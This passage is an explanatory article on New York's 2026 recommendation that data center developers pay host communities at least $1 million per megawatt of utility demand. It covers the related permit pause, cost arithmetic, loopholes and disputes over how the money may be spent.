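# New York State's recommendation that data centers pay host communities $1 million per megawatt

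## What New York recommended and why

On September 15, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York released a Community Investment Framework for data centers, a negotiating guide for local governments that receive proposals to build them. Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, wrote the framework on Hochul's instructions. The framework's central recommendation is that local governments seek at least $1 million in community investment for each megawatt of power that a proposed data center will draw from the utility, CNA reported the same day. At that rate, a 50-megawatt data center would bring $50 million to its host community, the municipality where it stands.

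The state addressed the framework to municipalities, other local governments and industrial development agencies, according to Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026). An industrial development agency is a local public body that can exempt a project from taxes. This gives it something to trade with a developer, but the exemptions can also offset part of what a town gains. *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, urged the state to discourage these agencies from waiving state sales tax.

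The framework is voluntary, according to Infobae and BKReader's *New York Unveils Data Center Investment Framework*. A town may ask for less than the benchmark, or for nothing, and a developer may refuse. This was less clear in the summer, when Empire State Development described its draft as a "standardized expectation" for large projects. The law firm Hodgson Russ could not tell, in its *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), whether the state would write the framework into its regulations or leave it as a resource for towns. For now it is a resource, though the state's backing may still give the figure some influence in negotiations.

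### Why data centers, and why megawatts

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest, known in the industry as "hyperscale", hold thousands of servers and need a great deal of electricity and a steady supply of water for cooling, according to WKBW's *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*, a report from Portland, New York. In March 2026, Portland's town board gave its "general approval" to the idea of building one on a former golf course, which gives some sense of the land involved.

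A megawatt is one million watts and measures power, the rate at which a facility uses electricity. A 50-megawatt data center running at full load for a day uses 1,200 megawatt-hours. Electrical capacity is a better guide to a data center's size than floor area, because two buildings with the same footprint can hold very different amounts of computing. Capacity limits how many servers can run at once and determines how much power the grid must be able to deliver. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat that the cooling system has to remove.

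Data center requests in the New York grid operator's queue totaled nearly 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) in May 2026, more than two-thirds of it added in 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First-in-the-Nation Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Many of those projects will probably never be built. In a November assessment, the grid operator projected only 2,700 MW of extra demand from large customers, including factories as well as data centers. Even so, it forecast a statewide power shortfall for the first time, of about 225 MW in 2033 and more than 1,850 MW in 2036, as Business Standard's *New York faces looming power shortage as data centre demand surges* reported.

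A data center employs construction crews for a while and then a small permanent staff, so it brings a host community less in wages than a factory of comparable size would. Wages are the usual reason a town puts up with traffic, noise and new sewer lines. When the framework came out, Hope Knight, the president of Empire State Development, conceded in a statement quoted by CNA that data centers "are not major local job generators". The argument is that without the jobs, the benefit has to come as money or public works, and somebody has to negotiate for it. The framework's stated aim is for host communities to "share equitably in the long-term economic value created by these projects".

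Infobae reports that Empire State Development also wanted to strengthen localities in negotiations with companies that have more technical and legal capacity. A town that has never hosted a data center does not know what others have obtained, and a published figure at least gives it a number to start from.

### From the order to the framework

Hochul initially resisted a pause on data centers. In May 2026 she told reporters that she wanted communities to benefit from data centers but was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). In June the Legislature passed its own, stricter moratorium bill, which she had not acted on as of early December. On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, which paused certain state permits for large data centers and commissioned the framework. She said the scale of the projects in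 about 30 pending applications had helped change her mind.

The order's definition of a data center, which Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes, starts from a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment for handling data. Such a facility counts as a data center under the order if it meets three conditions:

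1. It has uninterruptible power supplies and specialized cooling for dense computing, "and/or" cybersecurity systems built for secure digital operations.
2. It provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, whether to customers, to its owner or to affiliated businesses, often around the clock.
3. It consumes, or can consume, 50 MW or more.

The third condition is the most important. Because it is based on the maximum power a facility can consume, an operator cannot escape the order by running a large site at half load. The reference to adjoining sites should also make it hard to split one campus into several smaller projects on paper.

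Accounts of the exemptions differ slightly. The National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists data centers used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) lists research (including quantum computing and biomedical work), higher education research and medical care, but not manufacturing. It also lists the activities of Empire AI, a research consortium that Hochul launched and that runs a supercomputer in Buffalo. Neither list includes the commercial data centers behind the current boom.

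Empire State Development released an outline of the framework on the day Hochul signed the order, and took comments on it until August 13. The $1 million figure was already there. The order gave the agency 60 days to finish, which put the deadline at September 12, a Saturday; the framework appeared the following Tuesday. Tom's Hardware's *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* lists the six principles in the published version:

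1. a benchmark of $1 million in investment per megawatt of utility demand;
2. long-term planning, including for the day the data center leaves;
3. a plan for the running costs of whatever the money builds;
4. a list of local priorities for investment;
5. confirmation of local ownership of the funded projects;
6. clear timelines, above all for investments spread over several years.

Only the first principle is about the size of the payment. The next two come from a worry that a town could end up with a new building it cannot afford to maintain, or with an empty data center. Empire State Development also advises localities to involve residents, bring in decision-makers and lawyers, and keep some flexibility.

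### What the permit pause stops

The pause applies to one state agency, the Department of Environmental Conservation, which may not issue discretionary permits (those that require an official's judgment) for building or expanding a data center of 50 MW or more. Applications the department deemed complete before July 14 can go ahead, and the department holds the rest.

Greenberg Traurig and The National Law Review agree that the order does not affect local permits, so a town board can still review a site plan, change its zoning or negotiate with a developer. A project that needs no discretionary permit from the department is not subject to the pause. The environmental law group Earthjustice considers this a gap. In a November release, readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), it argued that even some of the largest data centers can avoid state permitting, depending on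 where and how developers build them, and it called for a mandatory permit. Towns may therefore need the framework before the pause ends, both for projects the pause does not cover and for talks that start during it.

Sources differ on how long the pause will last. Hochul's office said "up to one year" and expected the environmental review behind the pause to take up to a year too, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the governor's news release. Carter Ledyard & Milburn accordingly treats July 14, 2027 as the outer limit. Greenberg Traurig reads the order as setting no hard deadline, with the pause lasting until the Department of Public Service, the staff of the state's utility regulator, submits a final environmental impact statement and accompanying findings. Hodgson Russ also ties the end of the pause to the final statement, and Mondaq's table of the order's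 directives lists no due date for the review.

The event-based reading seems better because it follows the mechanism that all these accounts describe. On that reading, the year is the governor's forecast of how long the review will take, and the pause will be extended if the review takes longer.

### Where the environmental review stands

The document is a *generic* environmental impact statement. The National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026) explains that a generic statement examines the effects of a whole class of projects, rather than of one project as an ordinary statement does, and that later reviews of particular sites can build on it.

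In early December 2026 this review was still near its beginning. The Public Service Commission, the utility regulator, issued a draft of the scope, which sets what the statement will cover, on September 17, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). The draft includes water, air quality, noise, farmland, public health, effects on disadvantaged communities, and changes to the rules for connecting large users to the grid and dividing up the cost.

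Much of the dispute since then has been about that list. The commission first set an October 20 deadline for comments. In the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026), Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings, arguing that the state may never examine a question the scope leaves out. They seem to have gained about two weeks, since *Protect New York from Data Center Threats*, an appeal by the environmental group NRDC, gives November 4 as the closing date. Earthjustice and 23 other groups then told the commission that the draft focused too much on grid connections and too little on energy bills, air, water and noise. New York City also asked for clarifications.

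The commission held a technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice asked for a second one on November 16, in readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), because speakers at the first had assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035 or 2040. The commission appears not to have adopted a final scope by early December. It still has to do that and then produce the statement and its findings in the little over seven months left of the governor's year. It could finish in time, but the pause may well outlast July 2027.

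### Community investment, taxes and grid charges

The benchmark covers only community investment, which is one of the payments a data center might make to public bodies. The developer pays it to the host community under an agreement the two negotiate, and owes it only because of that agreement. The money is for local needs such as roads, housing or child care, and part of it may go into a Community Investment Fund that the locality runs.

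A data center on taxable land owes local property tax whether or not anyone has negotiated a benefits agreement, unless an industrial development agency grants it an exemption.

Grid charges pay for the electrical system. When a large customer connects, the utility may have to build substations or strengthen lines. The New York Public Service Commission (2026) said in a February order that large users should bear the cost of upgrades that directly benefit them, and that other customers need protection from the costs of connecting and supplying data centers. Lawyers and regulators call this "beneficiary pays".

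The proposed New York Grid Acceleration Fund would go further. According to Phillips Lytle (2026), another law firm, it would use developers' money to finance grid improvements, buy clean energy, support demand response (arrangements under which large users cut consumption when the grid is strained) and establish an insurance pool for projects that fall through. If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, its remaining customers can end up paying for it, and the pool would cover some of that loss. Hochul has directed the Department of Public Service only to consider such a fund. The department's staff have until February 12, 2027 to deliver a wider proposal on connecting large users, according to Greenberg Traurig.

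A locality would run the Community Investment Fund for its own residents, while the Grid Acceleration Fund would serve electricity customers across the state. The state could require contributions to the Grid Acceleration Fund.

The two are not completely separate, however. According to Hodgson Russ's summary of the July outline, community investment could pay for public infrastructure, including energy and transmission as well as parks and sewers. A developer could use that to argue that a new power line should count toward the $1 million per megawatt. If the line mainly serves the data center, a town that accepts the argument gives the developer credit for something the developer should pay for anyway.

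## What the $1 million per megawatt measures

The benchmark applies to the power that each data center expects to draw from its utility. The host community and the developer negotiate when and how the money is paid, according to Infobae and BKReader.

The wording changed slightly over the summer. In July, Hodgson Russ described a recommended contribution of $1 million per megawatt of "anticipated utility demand per project", and Greenberg Traurig described a "suggested contribution level". By September the recommendation was for "at least" that much, according to CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*. The outline may already have meant a minimum, since the words "minimum threshold" appear in Reinvent Albany's copy, but that copy includes the group's own edits, so the phrase may not be the state's. Because the guide is voluntary, the change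 matters mainly for bargaining. A town has a stronger case for asking for more than $1 million per megawatt if that figure is a minimum rather than a suggested level.

Greenberg Traurig also wrote "power demand" where Hodgson Russ wrote "utility demand". The difference matters for a data center that generates some of its own electricity, because it needs more power than it takes from the utility. CNA, BKReader and Tom's Hardware all use "utility demand" for the published version, so that reading is safer.

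Utilities normally define "demand" as a customer's highest average power draw over a short interval. If Empire State Development uses the term this way, the benchmark does not depend on how much energy a data center uses over a year. Two sites that each peak at 100 MW would both have a benchmark of $100 million, even if one runs at its peak all year and the other averages half that.

### The scale and the missing explanation

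According to Reinvent Albany's copy, the outline included a scale that rose in 50 MW steps from $50 million at 50 MW to $400 million at 400 MW. The rate is $1 million per megawatt at every size, with no discount for large projects. The yearly columns below spread each sum over 20 years, first without interest and then at 5 percent interest.

| Utility demand | Benchmark | Per year, no interest | Per year, 5% interest |
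|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | $50 million | $2.5 million | $4.0 million |
| 100 MW | $100 million | $5 million | $8.0 million |
| 200 MW | $200 million | $10 million | $16.0 million |
| 300 MW | $300 million | $15 million | $24.1 million |
| 400 MW | $400 million | $20 million | $32.1 million |

The upper rows are plausible. About thirty projects that could operate as data centers applied to connect to the state grid between 2020 and the end of 2025, averaging almost 300 MW each, according to Infobae's *El auge de centros de datos impulsa debate energético en Nueva York* (2026). At $1 million per megawatt, a project of that size would bring nearly $300 million, or almost $30,000 per resident in a town of 10,000 people.

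Neither the press coverage nor the law firms' alerts explain why the state chose $1 million per megawatt. Hope Knight came closest when she said the lack of local jobs gives data centers an economic profile that "differs from traditional manufacturing". That explains why a town might ask for money, but not how much. The state does not seem to have taken the number from local practice either, since Hodgson Russ considers it significantly higher than the amounts in typical host community agreements.

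My best guess would be that the roundness of the figure was part of its appeal, but the sources do not settle this.

A flat rate does not account for the cooling system, the condition of local roads or the size of the town, all of which would probably affect a figure based on actual costs. Some burdens, such as water for cooling, grow roughly in proportion to a data center's size, but a 400 MW campus does not need eight times as many fire stations as a 50 MW one.

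### What it comes to per year

Towns budget by the year, so a one-time sum is easier to judge as an annual amount. Spread evenly over 20 years, $1 million per megawatt is $50,000 a year. This understates its value, because money in hand today can earn interest. The level annual payment worth the same as $1 million today, at 5 percent interest over 20 years, is

$1,000,000 × 0.05 / (1 − 1.05^−20) ≈ $80,200.

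At full load all year, each megawatt of demand uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. The benchmark then adds about $5.70 to the cost of each megawatt-hour without interest, or about $9.20 (a little under one cent per kilowatt-hour) with interest. Full load is a high estimate, although NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of the state's grid operator, notes that many proposed large facilities would run continuously or nearly so. If a site averages 70 percent of its peak, the added cost rises to about $8.20 per megawatt-hour without interest and $13.10 with it.

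The value of the payment also depends on when it is made. Suppose a developer pays the benchmark in 20 annual installments of $50,000 per megawatt. The town can announce that it obtained $1 million per megawatt, but at 5 percent interest the installments are worth only about $623,000 per megawatt when the two sides sign. For a 50 MW data center, that is about $31 million rather than $50 million. Ten annual installments of $100,000 per megawatt would be worth about $772,000 per megawatt.

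None of the coverage mentions an adjustment for interest or inflation, so the benchmark is presumably a nominal sum. A town that accepts 20 annual installments would need about $1.6 million per megawatt in total to match $1 million up front, and it also risks losing the remaining payments if the operator leaves.

### What it comes to as a share of construction cost

The benchmark's size relative to a developer's costs depends mostly on who buys the chips. Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, announced in February 2026, and its expanded project in El Paso, Texas, are each $10 billion projects for 1 gigawatt. That is $10 million per megawatt, so the benchmark would equal 10 percent of the cost.

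Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave investors a much higher figure in August 2025, $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of AI data center, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. By his figures, the benchmark is about 2 percent of the full cost and between 4 and 7 percent of the cost excluding Nvidia's share. Meta's totals are too low to include a full set of AI chips at those prices, so they presumably cover mainly the buildings, power equipment and cooling.

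These figures are rough, because companies round their announcements and a campus may take years to reach its advertised capacity. But the gap between 2 percent and 10 percent is large enough to matter in a negotiation. A technology company that builds a data center and fills it with its own chips would face the same benchmark as a developer that builds only the shell and leases it to a tenant. For the technology company, the payment would be comparable to a small overrun in its hardware budget. For the developer, it would equal a tenth of total costs, and the developer would try to recover the money through the rent.

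### Sites that generate their own power

A data center that needs 300 MW and generates 200 MW of it on site has a utility demand of 100 MW, so its benchmark is $100 million rather than $300 million. Under the order, it still counts as a 300 MW data center. A site that generated all of its own power would have a benchmark of zero.

This looks like a weakness in the measure. The building takes up the same land and brings the same construction traffic wherever its electricity comes from, and gas turbines on the site add noise and exhaust. Infobae cites a gas-powered data center in Memphis that increased air pollution. Separate grid charges are supposed to pay for strain on the grid, so that strain is a weak reason to base the payment on utility demand. A better reason is that the utility also needs to know how much power the site will draw, which gives the town an outside number to check.

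Infobae reports that Hochul also suggested making data centers either generate their own power or pay extra, so that other customers do not subsidize them. That may be good for ratepayers, but a developer that generated its own power would lower its benchmark by $1 million for each megawatt it no longer took from the utility.

The problem may be limited for now. Most large users waiting to connect to the grid have said they do not intend to build new on-site generation, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) from NYISO MMU, the grid operator's market monitor. But that count would not include data centers that plan to operate entirely off the grid.

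Backup service can also make anticipated utility demand ambiguous. If the 300 MW site needs the utility to supply all its power when its own generators fail, its anticipated demand could be 100 MW when they are running and 300 MW when they fail. The utility has to be able to deliver 300 MW, which gives the town a decent argument for using that figure. The choice changes the payment by $200 million, so the agreement should state which figure applies.

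### Small projects, phases and expansions

A 49 MW project falls just below the order's definition of a data center, and the outline's scale starts at 50 MW. Because the framework is voluntary, a town could still ask for $49 million, which is the same rate per megawatt. The project would affect the town practically as much as a 50 MW one. The developer could reply that the state meant the benchmark for larger projects. Avoiding the permit pause is a stronger reason to stop at 49 MW than avoiding the payment.

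The Legislature's moratorium bill would close off much of that route. It defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of 1 MW or more (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would halt new permits for one year for data centers with a peak load above 20 MW (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*).

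Building a campus in phases does not change the total, because the rate is flat. Four phases of 100 MW come to $400 million whether the town counts them as one project or four. To keep a developer from avoiding the payment by splitting a campus into pieces smaller than 50 MW, a town can copy the order's rule on contiguous sites, which Phillips Lytle also notes, into its own agreement. Separate sites on opposite sides of town would be harder to count as one project.

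Phasing does change who bears the risk that later phases are never built. If the developer pays for all 400 MW at the start, it may pay for buildings it never puts up. If it pays phase by phase, the town may enlarge its sewage plant for the full campus and then receive only the first $100 million. A sensible compromise might be for the developer to pay at the start for works that the town must build at full size, and to pay the rest with each phase.

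Expansion is the only case here for which the coverage reports direct advice from the state. BKReader says the framework encourages local governments to require additional contributions if a data center expands "or increases its infrastructure demands". If a local government required this at the benchmark rate, a site that grew from 100 MW to 150 MW would owe another $50 million.

The second half of that advice is useful because a data center can need more power without getting bigger. An operator that replaced its servers with denser ones might go from 100 MW to 130 MW in the same building, which would add $30 million to the benchmark. If the 300 MW site with its own generators shut them down and took all its power from the utility, its utility demand would rise by 200 MW and the benchmark by $200 million.

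A change of business can also matter. NYISO MMU gives the example of a cryptocurrency mine that promises to cut its consumption when the grid is under strain, then converts to a less flexible use. The monitor finds it unclear whether any restriction applies to such a change after the project has signed its connection agreement. The change might not raise the mine's peak demand, in which case a clause based only on megawatts would not cover it.

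### When the forecast is wrong

The July wording refers to *anticipated* demand, so the benchmark is based on a forecast. Read literally, if a developer expects to draw 200 MW but ends up drawing 120 MW, the benchmark is still $200 million rather than $120 million, and the developer gets no refund. A developer would probably want the payments to be based on actual use.

Both sides can check the forecast later. Infobae reports that the framework calls for annual reports to the host community once a data center is operating, covering its energy demand and its contributions to the fund. Reinvent Albany's copy of the outline also includes a yearly calculation of dollars invested per megawatt of demand, though the group may have added that line.

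The reports would not establish which year's demand to compare with the forecast. A data center can take several years to fill with servers, so low demand in its second year might mean that the forecast was too high or only that some servers have yet to be installed. An agreement could set a date for the comparison and require a further payment if the site has drawn more power than forecast.

The developer also has reason to give the utility a high forecast, to reserve enough capacity, and the town a low one, to owe less. The simplest protection is to base the town's payment on the number in the developer's application to connect to the grid or in its agreement with the utility.

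### Why $9 billion is not a forecast

Tom's Hardware wrote that the framework could bring New York towns more than $9 billion. Developers had reportedly requested up to 9,000 MW from the state grid, and Tom's Hardware multiplied that by $1 million.

The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the megawatt count. The New York State Senate release lists 28 large data centers in the grid operator's queue with a combined 9,682 MW. That capacity would give $9.7 billion and may be the source of the 9,000 MW figure. Mondaq attributes nearly 12 gigawatts to data centers, which would give almost $12 billion, but that capacity looks too high for data centers alone. NYISO counted 12,670 MW in the queue on May 1, 2026, for 51 large projects of all kinds, including semiconductor plants and hydrogen production.

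The bigger problem is that a place in the queue is only a request. Of those 51 projects, one was under construction and 33 had not completed the study of their effects on the grid. Some may be duplicates. Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* (2026) describes developers hedging by queueing the same project in several locations, which creates "ghost load". Only about 500 MW of large users, mostly cryptocurrency mines, entered service in New York over the past decade, according to NYISO MMU.

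The queue also leaves out some projects. Large users have to enter it only if they connect to the main transmission system with more than 10 MW of demand, or to local lines with more than 80 MW. A 60 MW data center on local lines would not appear in the queue, but its benchmark would be $60 million. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate of "$9 billion or more" and notes that its total excludes sites that bring their own power. That exclusion does not justify the "or more", because power that a site generates for itself does not count toward the benchmark.

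NYISO forecasts that at most about 2,880 MW of the queued demand will be on the system by 2040. Data centers make up roughly three-quarters of the queue. If they make up the same share of the demand that is connected, payments at the benchmark rate would total about $2.2 billion over 14 years, or about $160 million a year statewide. This assumes that every host community asks for the full amount and gets it.

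## What the money may be spent on

Under the framework, a host community can spend a developer's money on almost any public purpose. Part or all of the money would go into the fund. The table compares the most detailed list of eligible uses, from Hodgson Russ's summary of the July outline, with the uses that Infobae and BKReader named in September. Both outlets gave short lists, so a use missing from the right-hand column may still be in the framework.

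| Area | Examples in the July outline | Named in September coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Public infrastructure | parks, water, sewers, roads, energy, transmission, transit, recycling | roads, water, sewers, transit, parks |
| Community institutions | libraries, hospitals, senior centers, food banks, museums | no |
| Housing | affordable, workforce and senior housing; weatherization | affordable and workforce housing |
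| Job training | community colleges, apprenticeships | yes |
| Child care | new centers, safety upgrades, scholarships | yes |
| Broadband | fiber, wireless, digital literacy classes | yes |
| Public safety | fire and police stations, emergency medical services, cybersecurity | yes |
| Schools | expansions, K-12 programming, libraries, athletics | yes |
| Vacant or run-down property | rehabilitation, historic restoration, streetscapes | yes |
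| Small businesses | no separate category | yes |
| Other local priorities | environment, energy, infrastructure, community needs | no |

The July list ruled out very little because the category in its last row is open-ended. It is more useful as a set of examples, showing a town board that the state considers an ambulance service or a child care center a normal thing to ask for. BKReader reports that the state also advises localities to identify their priorities before talks begin. Otherwise the developer will probably propose the projects, and it has reason to favor cheap ones.

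Several of these uses are services rather than buildings, and a one-time payment suits them poorly because their running costs continue.

### Promises outside the fund

Hodgson Russ lists two other sets of commitments separately from the fund. Good-neighbor commitments concern the site. The examples given in July were landscaping, design, noise and light pollution, and the September accounts add water use. Labor commitments concern the people who build and run the data center, and include prevailing wages (the standard pay for a trade in the area), local hiring, apprenticeships and agreements with unions.

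According to Infobae, the annual reports to the host community should also cover jobs, water use and environmental effects. The state recommends limiting nondisclosure agreements to trade secrets and commercially sensitive information that New York's Freedom of Information Law protects. Without such a limit, residents may not learn what a town is negotiating until it has agreed.

These promises cost the developer money but add nothing to the fund. Their separate listing suggests that a sound wall should not count toward the $1 million per megawatt, though none of the accounts says so outright. If a 100 MW project spent $15 million on quieter fans and screening and the town counted that spending toward the total, the community investment would fall from $100 million to $85 million.

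Job training is the most awkward item because it is an eligible use of the fund, while workforce development is also a labor commitment. A developer could pay a community college to train the developer's future technicians and claim to have met both obligations. To prevent this, the parties can specify in their agreement which training counts toward each obligation.

### Repairing harm or sharing value

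The main dispute over the list is whether the money should repair harm the data center causes or may pay for anything residents value. Reinvent Albany's copy of the outline contains both positions in one sentence, which says the fund's investments should "advance the long-term economic vitality and quality of life of the host community" and should "mitigate the negative effects of data centers". The second phrase is presumably the group's replacement for the first, since it matches the group's argument.

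Reinvent Albany says it has seen many community benefits agreements that do little about a project's effects and amount to payoffs for local power brokers, community groups and residents. It adds that the money often comes from the public, because companies that receive tax breaks return part of them as gifts, and that local officials then approve projects for what they can get now rather than for measurable long-term benefits. The group would therefore limit the fund to lasting infrastructure directly related to data center operations, such as grid upgrades, wastewater treatment plants and irrigation systems.

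The claim about past agreements is plausible, but the group gives no examples in its comments. The claim about recycled subsidies applies only where a project gets subsidies. The argument about officials' incentives is stronger, but it favors repairs less clearly than the group suggests, because a town board can want a new sewage plant as much as a new library and can approve a bad project to get either.

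Reinvent Albany's proposal also combines two tests that often give different results. One is whether an investment is lasting and broadly shared, and the other is whether it relates to the data center. A new school wing would serve children for decades but fail the second test. The group opposes enhanced K-12 programming and child care because they "have nothing to do with impacts of data centers". This is mostly right, since a data center with few permanent workers brings few new children to town.

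The state treats the payment as the host community's share of the project's economic value. The payment therefore does not have to match any damage, and the town may spend it on whatever it lacks. The argument for local choice is that towns have different needs. Empire State Development described the outline as "offering flexibility to tailor investments to local needs", and Infobae reports that localities can adapt the published model to their own circumstances.

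New York has a precedent for a broad fund in the very large investment package that the Syracuse area negotiated with the chipmaker Micron. Rob Simpson, who leads a business group there, said at a roundtable with Governor Hochul that a state policy framework had helped his community negotiate the package, and he urged her to do the same for data centers, according to CenterState CEO's *Rob Simpson Takes Part in Gov. Kathy Hochul's Roundtable*. But a chip factory has a much larger permanent workforce than a data center, and its workers need homes, schools and child care. If the state borrowed from the Micron package, that may help explain why those items are on a list for data centers.

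The two sides disagree about what the payment is for, which affects both its size and its uses. If the money is for repairs, the amount should depend on the damage. Yet Reinvent Albany's edited copy kept the flat scale, which comes to $300 million at 300 MW, and labeled the sums as money "to Mitigate Project Impacts". Once the developer has paid for its own grid connection and kept its good-neighbor promises, a small town would probably struggle to find $300 million worth of remaining harm. Officials would then either leave money unspent or count projects such as a library as mitigation.

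Nothing in the coverage suggests that the state would require a town to deal with harm from the data center first, so a town could spend the money on an athletic field while the neighbors' wells run low. A sensible rule would be to pay for repairs first and let the town decide how to spend the rest. This would also be easier to defend legally, because a town has a weaker legal case when it *demands* money unrelated to harm as a condition of a permit.

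Some of the best uses serve two purposes. In July, committee members in Lysander, a town in central New York, drew up a wish list, *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (2026). They wanted the developer to pay for all infrastructure upgrades and any rise in the cost of buying energy and water. They also suggested making the new water, sewer and broadband lines large enough to serve nearby residents who have no service. The data center needs some of those lines anyway, so the extra capacity should cost much less than a separate project.

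### The Bronx model

Reinvent Albany's model for the fund is a $105 million commitment by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's subways and buses. Since January 2025, the MTA has charged drivers a toll, generally $9 at peak hours, to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. Planners had projected that some trucks would avoid the toll by taking other highways, including the Cross Bronx Expressway, and worsen air pollution there.

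MTA's *Congestion Pricing provides $330M in mitigation funding* (2026) lists 13 communities in New York and New Jersey, all with high pollution and chronic disease before the tolls began, though the group describes this as money for the Bronx. The five communities in the Bronx get $76.9 million. An earlier version of the page, MTA's *Congestion Pricing provides $330M in mitigation* (2026), explains that the authority divided the original $100 million according to how many people live in the affected census tracts. The authority later added $5 million for the Hunts Point and Mott Haven area.

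The $105 million pays for six measures:

- $30 million to renovate parks and green space;
- $20 million for asthma programs;
- $20 million for electric truck charging;
- $15 million to replace diesel refrigeration units at the Hunts Point Produce Market;
- $10 million for air filters in schools near highways;
- $10 million for roadside trees and shrubs.

Reinvent Albany likes that the authority reimburses city agencies for expanding existing programs, which avoids creating a slush fund. A town could follow the same procedure for a data center by forecasting the harm, finding out who will bear it, and paying an existing department to reduce it.

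Under this model, school spending can also count as mitigation. The filters are for schools within 300 meters of a highway. Another $11.1 million helps students manage their asthma, partly by giving them medication at school, and will bring 15 more Bronx schools into the program, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces $20 Million Investment in Congestion Pricing Mitigation Funds* (2026). A school next to a data center's gas turbines would have a similar claim to mitigation money, though not for general improvements to its curriculum.

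If a payment funds work that an agency would have done anyway, it frees up money in the agency's budget and residents get nothing extra. Gibson (2024) raised this problem before the tolls began. In *Bronx Borough President Vanessa Gibson Congestion Pricing Testimony*, she called the parks, filters and asthma center welcome but said they were "planned to happen or should be happening regardless". A town has the same problem if it lets a developer pay for road repaving it had already scheduled. It can avoid this by requiring that the developer's money add to the existing budget.

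The forecast harm has been small at most. In August 2026 the city's health department found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the toll zone (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*). Columbia University researchers working with a local advocacy group had found increases at 17 of 19 monitors in the South Bronx, but the average rise in fine particles was only 0.22 micrograms per cubic meter (Streetsblog NYC, 2026, *Need To Kill Cross Bronx Widening Plan Is Obvious*). By the researchers' rule of thumb, that would raise respiratory illness by about 0.05 percent. Their comparison was also a before-and-after one, which cannot show that the tolls caused the rise.

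The local measures are very unlikely to have prevented the harm, because most had barely started. In April 2026, more than a year after the tolls began, the authority had not yet chosen sites for the school filters, parks and roadside planting. By the end of June it had chosen them and had replaced 42 refrigeration units. Lower overnight tolls for trucks may have helped. Much of the money now goes toward addressing asthma and pollution that predate the tolls. That seems a good use, but it is closer to the general benefit that Reinvent Albany opposes than to repairing damage from the project.

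### Heat pumps and the other comments

While Reinvent Albany wanted a shorter list, the Building Decarbonization Coalition, which promotes clean energy in buildings, wanted a longer one. In an August 13 letter, *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), the coalition and 46 other organizations asked the state to name home energy upgrades as eligible investments. They listed heat pumps, heat pump water heaters, batteries, rooftop solar, electric vehicle chargers and thermal energy networks, which share heat among buildings through pipes.

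The coalition argued that state energy law and climate plans already commit agencies to supporting such upgrades, and that many households cannot afford the upfront cost. It also cited the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which had passed the Legislature but had not become law. The act would require large new data centers to fund programs that install much of this equipment in the homes of host community residents who want it.

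Its most interesting argument is that home upgrades are a form of grid infrastructure. Home batteries can offset some of the demand a data center adds during a heat wave, so the utility may need fewer new lines. On this view, a battery counts as mitigation even though it belongs to one household. The argument is strong for batteries, fairly strong for solar panels, and weaker for heat pumps, because replacing a gas or oil furnace with a heat pump increases electricity demand in winter. Some of the signatories sell this equipment, including the solar company Sunrun and the geothermal company Dandelion Energy.

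The letter slightly overstated the gap when it said the outline omitted residential energy upgrades. Hodgson Russ's summary includes weatherization and energy efficiency under housing, and local energy priorities under the open-ended category, so a town could probably have paid for heat pumps already. Naming such upgrades would mainly have made them easier to ask for. Al Stirpe, who chairs the Assembly's economic development committee, made a case similar to the letter's in his comments, according to the Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Statement from BDC on New York’s Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy* (2026).

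None of the coverage links a change in the published framework to a particular comment. The state evidently did not adopt Reinvent Albany's position on schools and child care, since Infobae and BKReader both list them as eligible. Neither outlet mentions heat pumps or home batteries, so the coalition probably did not get its explicit list, though a short press summary could easily omit such items. The good-neighbor commitment on water use and the limits on nondisclosure agreements may be additions, since Hodgson Russ mentioned neither in July. But its lists were only examples, and the outline may have included both.

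### The $10,000 checks in Hazle Township

Reinvent Albany also wanted energy affordability money to go to community-wide infrastructure "rather than checks to residents". In June 2026, the Missouri company NorthPoint Development began offering such checks in Pennsylvania, where it wants to build a 15-building data center campus on about 1,300 acres in Hazle Township. The township's supervisors rejected the plan 3–0 in November 2025, according to WVIA's *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026). NorthPoint sued and lost, and the township then paused data center applications until January, as PhillyVoice (2026) reported.

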